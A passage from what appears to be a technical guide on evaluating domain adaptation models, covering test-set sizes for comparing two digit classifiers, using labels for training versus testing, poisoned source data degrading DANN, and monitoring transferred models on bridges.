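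$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85\times 0.399}{0.0059} \approx 530$$

examples. That is 1,060 labels to check two models that had 30 labels for training. The number falls quickly as the harm grows, and ADDA's gap of 12.2 points would need about 220 per model.

Testing both models on the same images is much cheaper. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference between them. Only the share q of images that exactly one model gets right adds noise. With δ for the difference in accuracy, the number of shared test images is about

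$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{q}+0.84\sqrt{q-\delta^2}\big)^2}{\delta^2}$$

| Images that exactly one model gets right | Shared test images needed for a 7.7-point difference |
|---|---|
| 40% | 530 |
| 30% | 395 |
| 20% | 260 |
| 10% | 130 |

The first row is roughly what you would expect if the two models made mistakes independently. Models with the same architecture and the same target images usually share many mistakes, so a lower row is more realistic.

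The developer only needs to label the images on which the two models disagree, because the true label cannot change the comparison when both models predict the same digit. In the 20% row, the developer would draw 260 random scans, run both models, and label the 50 to 100 scans on which the predictions differ. The exact number depends on how often both models are wrong in different ways. These labels are enough to estimate the difference in accuracy between the models. Estimating the accuracy of either model would require labels for a random sample that includes scans on which they agree.

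A developer who only has to choose a model, without convincing a sceptic, needs fewer test images. With q at 20%, 100 shared test images would favour the better model about 96% of the time. With 30 images, the worse model would score higher about one time in six.

Detecting a difference of three points instead of 7.7, with q still at 20%, takes about 1,740 shared images. But a developer who can't detect a difference with several hundred test images will seldom lose much accuracy by choosing the wrong model.

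### When the labels are better spent on training

The target-only learner cannot train on labels reserved for the test set. When there are few labels, they are better used for training. In the digit experiments by Berthelot and colleagues, going from one to five labels per class (40 more labels) raised FixMatch+'s accuracy by 43 points, far more than a developer could gain by using those labels to choose between two mediocre models. Going from five to ten per class (50 more labels) added only 3.5 points, so from there on, extra labels are usually more useful in a test set.

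The learning curve levels off much more slowly on harder data. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, AdaMatch without a source still gained more than 11 points between 10 and 25 labels per class. In such a case, the developer might keep only a few hundred of several thousand labels for testing, which would still be enough to reveal a large loss.

With cross-validation, the developer can use the same labels for training and testing. The developer splits 100 labels into five groups of 20, trains on four groups, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test set once. The final model can then train on all 100 labels. This takes five times the computing, and the tested models are trained on 80 labels instead of 100, so the results slightly understate the target-only learner's performance when labels are scarce.

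### Tampered source data

The harm described so far came from data that no one had tampered with, but a developer who downloads a source dataset also has to consider that someone may have altered it. Mehra and colleagues added tampered examples to the source data, equal in number to 10% of the target data, and trained several adaptation methods on the result.

| DANN's target accuracy | SVHN → MNIST | MNIST → USPS | USPS → MNIST | Amazon → SLR pictures |
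|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model, clean data | 72.4% | 87.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| DANN, clean data | 78.1% | 92.2% | 92.7% | 84.1% |
| DANN, most harmful tampering | 1.5% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 59.8% |

Guessing would get 10% of the digits right, so accuracies near 1% mean that DANN almost always matched target classes with the wrong source classes. Pretraining on ImageNet reduced the damage on the office pictures but did not prevent it. A small number of consistent label errors, unlike the random ones in Wang and colleagues' tests, can determine which of two equally good alignments training finds.

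Label-free scores would probably miss much of this. Mehra and colleagues plotted the features and found that the tampered DANN had aligned the domains closely but matched the wrong classes. Ten labelled target images would expose the failure, since a classifier with 78% accuracy has less than a one in a million chance of getting all ten wrong. A target-only learner is immune to this attack because it never sees the source, though tampered target data could still harm it.

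### Running a transferred model: the example of bridges

Structural health monitoring uses sensors to look for damage in bridges and buildings. Engineers in this field badly want domain adaptation but find it hard to check. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (Zhang and Liang, 2025) reviews 68 studies that classify vibration measurements. The sources include computer simulations, laboratory scale models and other bridges. The target is a real structure, and almost all of its records show a healthy state because structures rarely fail where someone can measure the failure.

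Aligning domains with very different class proportions forces errors. If half of the simulated records show damage and 1% of the real ones do, perfect alignment with a perfect source classifier would turn at least 49% of the real records into false alarms. Alignment can also remove the signal needed to detect damage. Warm weather and a crack can both lower a bridge's vibration frequencies, so a method that removes the effect of temperature may also remove the evidence of a crack.

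The operator should first train a target-only model and keep it running beside the transferred model. For a bridge, this is usually a detector trained on the bridge's own healthy records that raises an alarm when new records look unusual. Zhang and Liang note that such detectors give little insight into what is damaged or where, so the source data has to supply this information. If the transferred model misses changes that the simple detector catches, the operator has reason to distrust it.

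Running both models also gives a warning that needs no labels. When two classifiers give different answers for a record, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of records, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. The disagreement doesn't show which one, but the operator can have an engineer look at the records where they differ.

The second requirement is a labelled target sample kept out of training and tuning. Inspections can supply healthy records, which are enough to measure false alarms. If a model raises no alarm on 300 independent healthy records, its false alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Records from a single week are not independent, because they share the same weather and traffic, so the sample should cover all seasons. Healthy records can't show how often the model misses damage. Without labelled damage from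 the target, an operator can't establish that the transferred model detects damage there, and shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety.

The operator should also choose a fallback, and the result that will trigger it, before deployment. If the transferred model fails the check, the operator switches to the target-only detector, or to more frequent inspections if that detector is too crude. For the post office, the fallback could be the target-only classifier, with human readers for uncertain scans. Deciding this in advance matters because Zhang and Liang found that studies in the field often neglect uncertainty estimates, so a model may report no uncertainty even when it is failing.

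Finally, the operator should repeat the check, because the target domain changes over time. Sensors drift and fail, traffic changes, and engineers strengthen old bridges, which alters how they vibrate. PAS or a distance such as MMD can serve as an alarm for changes in the inputs, but it can't show how they affected accuracy. The operator should also test on a fixed schedule, because the meaning of a measurement can change while its distribution stays the same. Monthly tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years, so after a failed test the operator should collect a second labelled sample and switch to the fallback only if that one fails too. After a repair or a change of sensors, the old labelled sample no longer describes the target, and the operator has to collect a new one before trusting either model.
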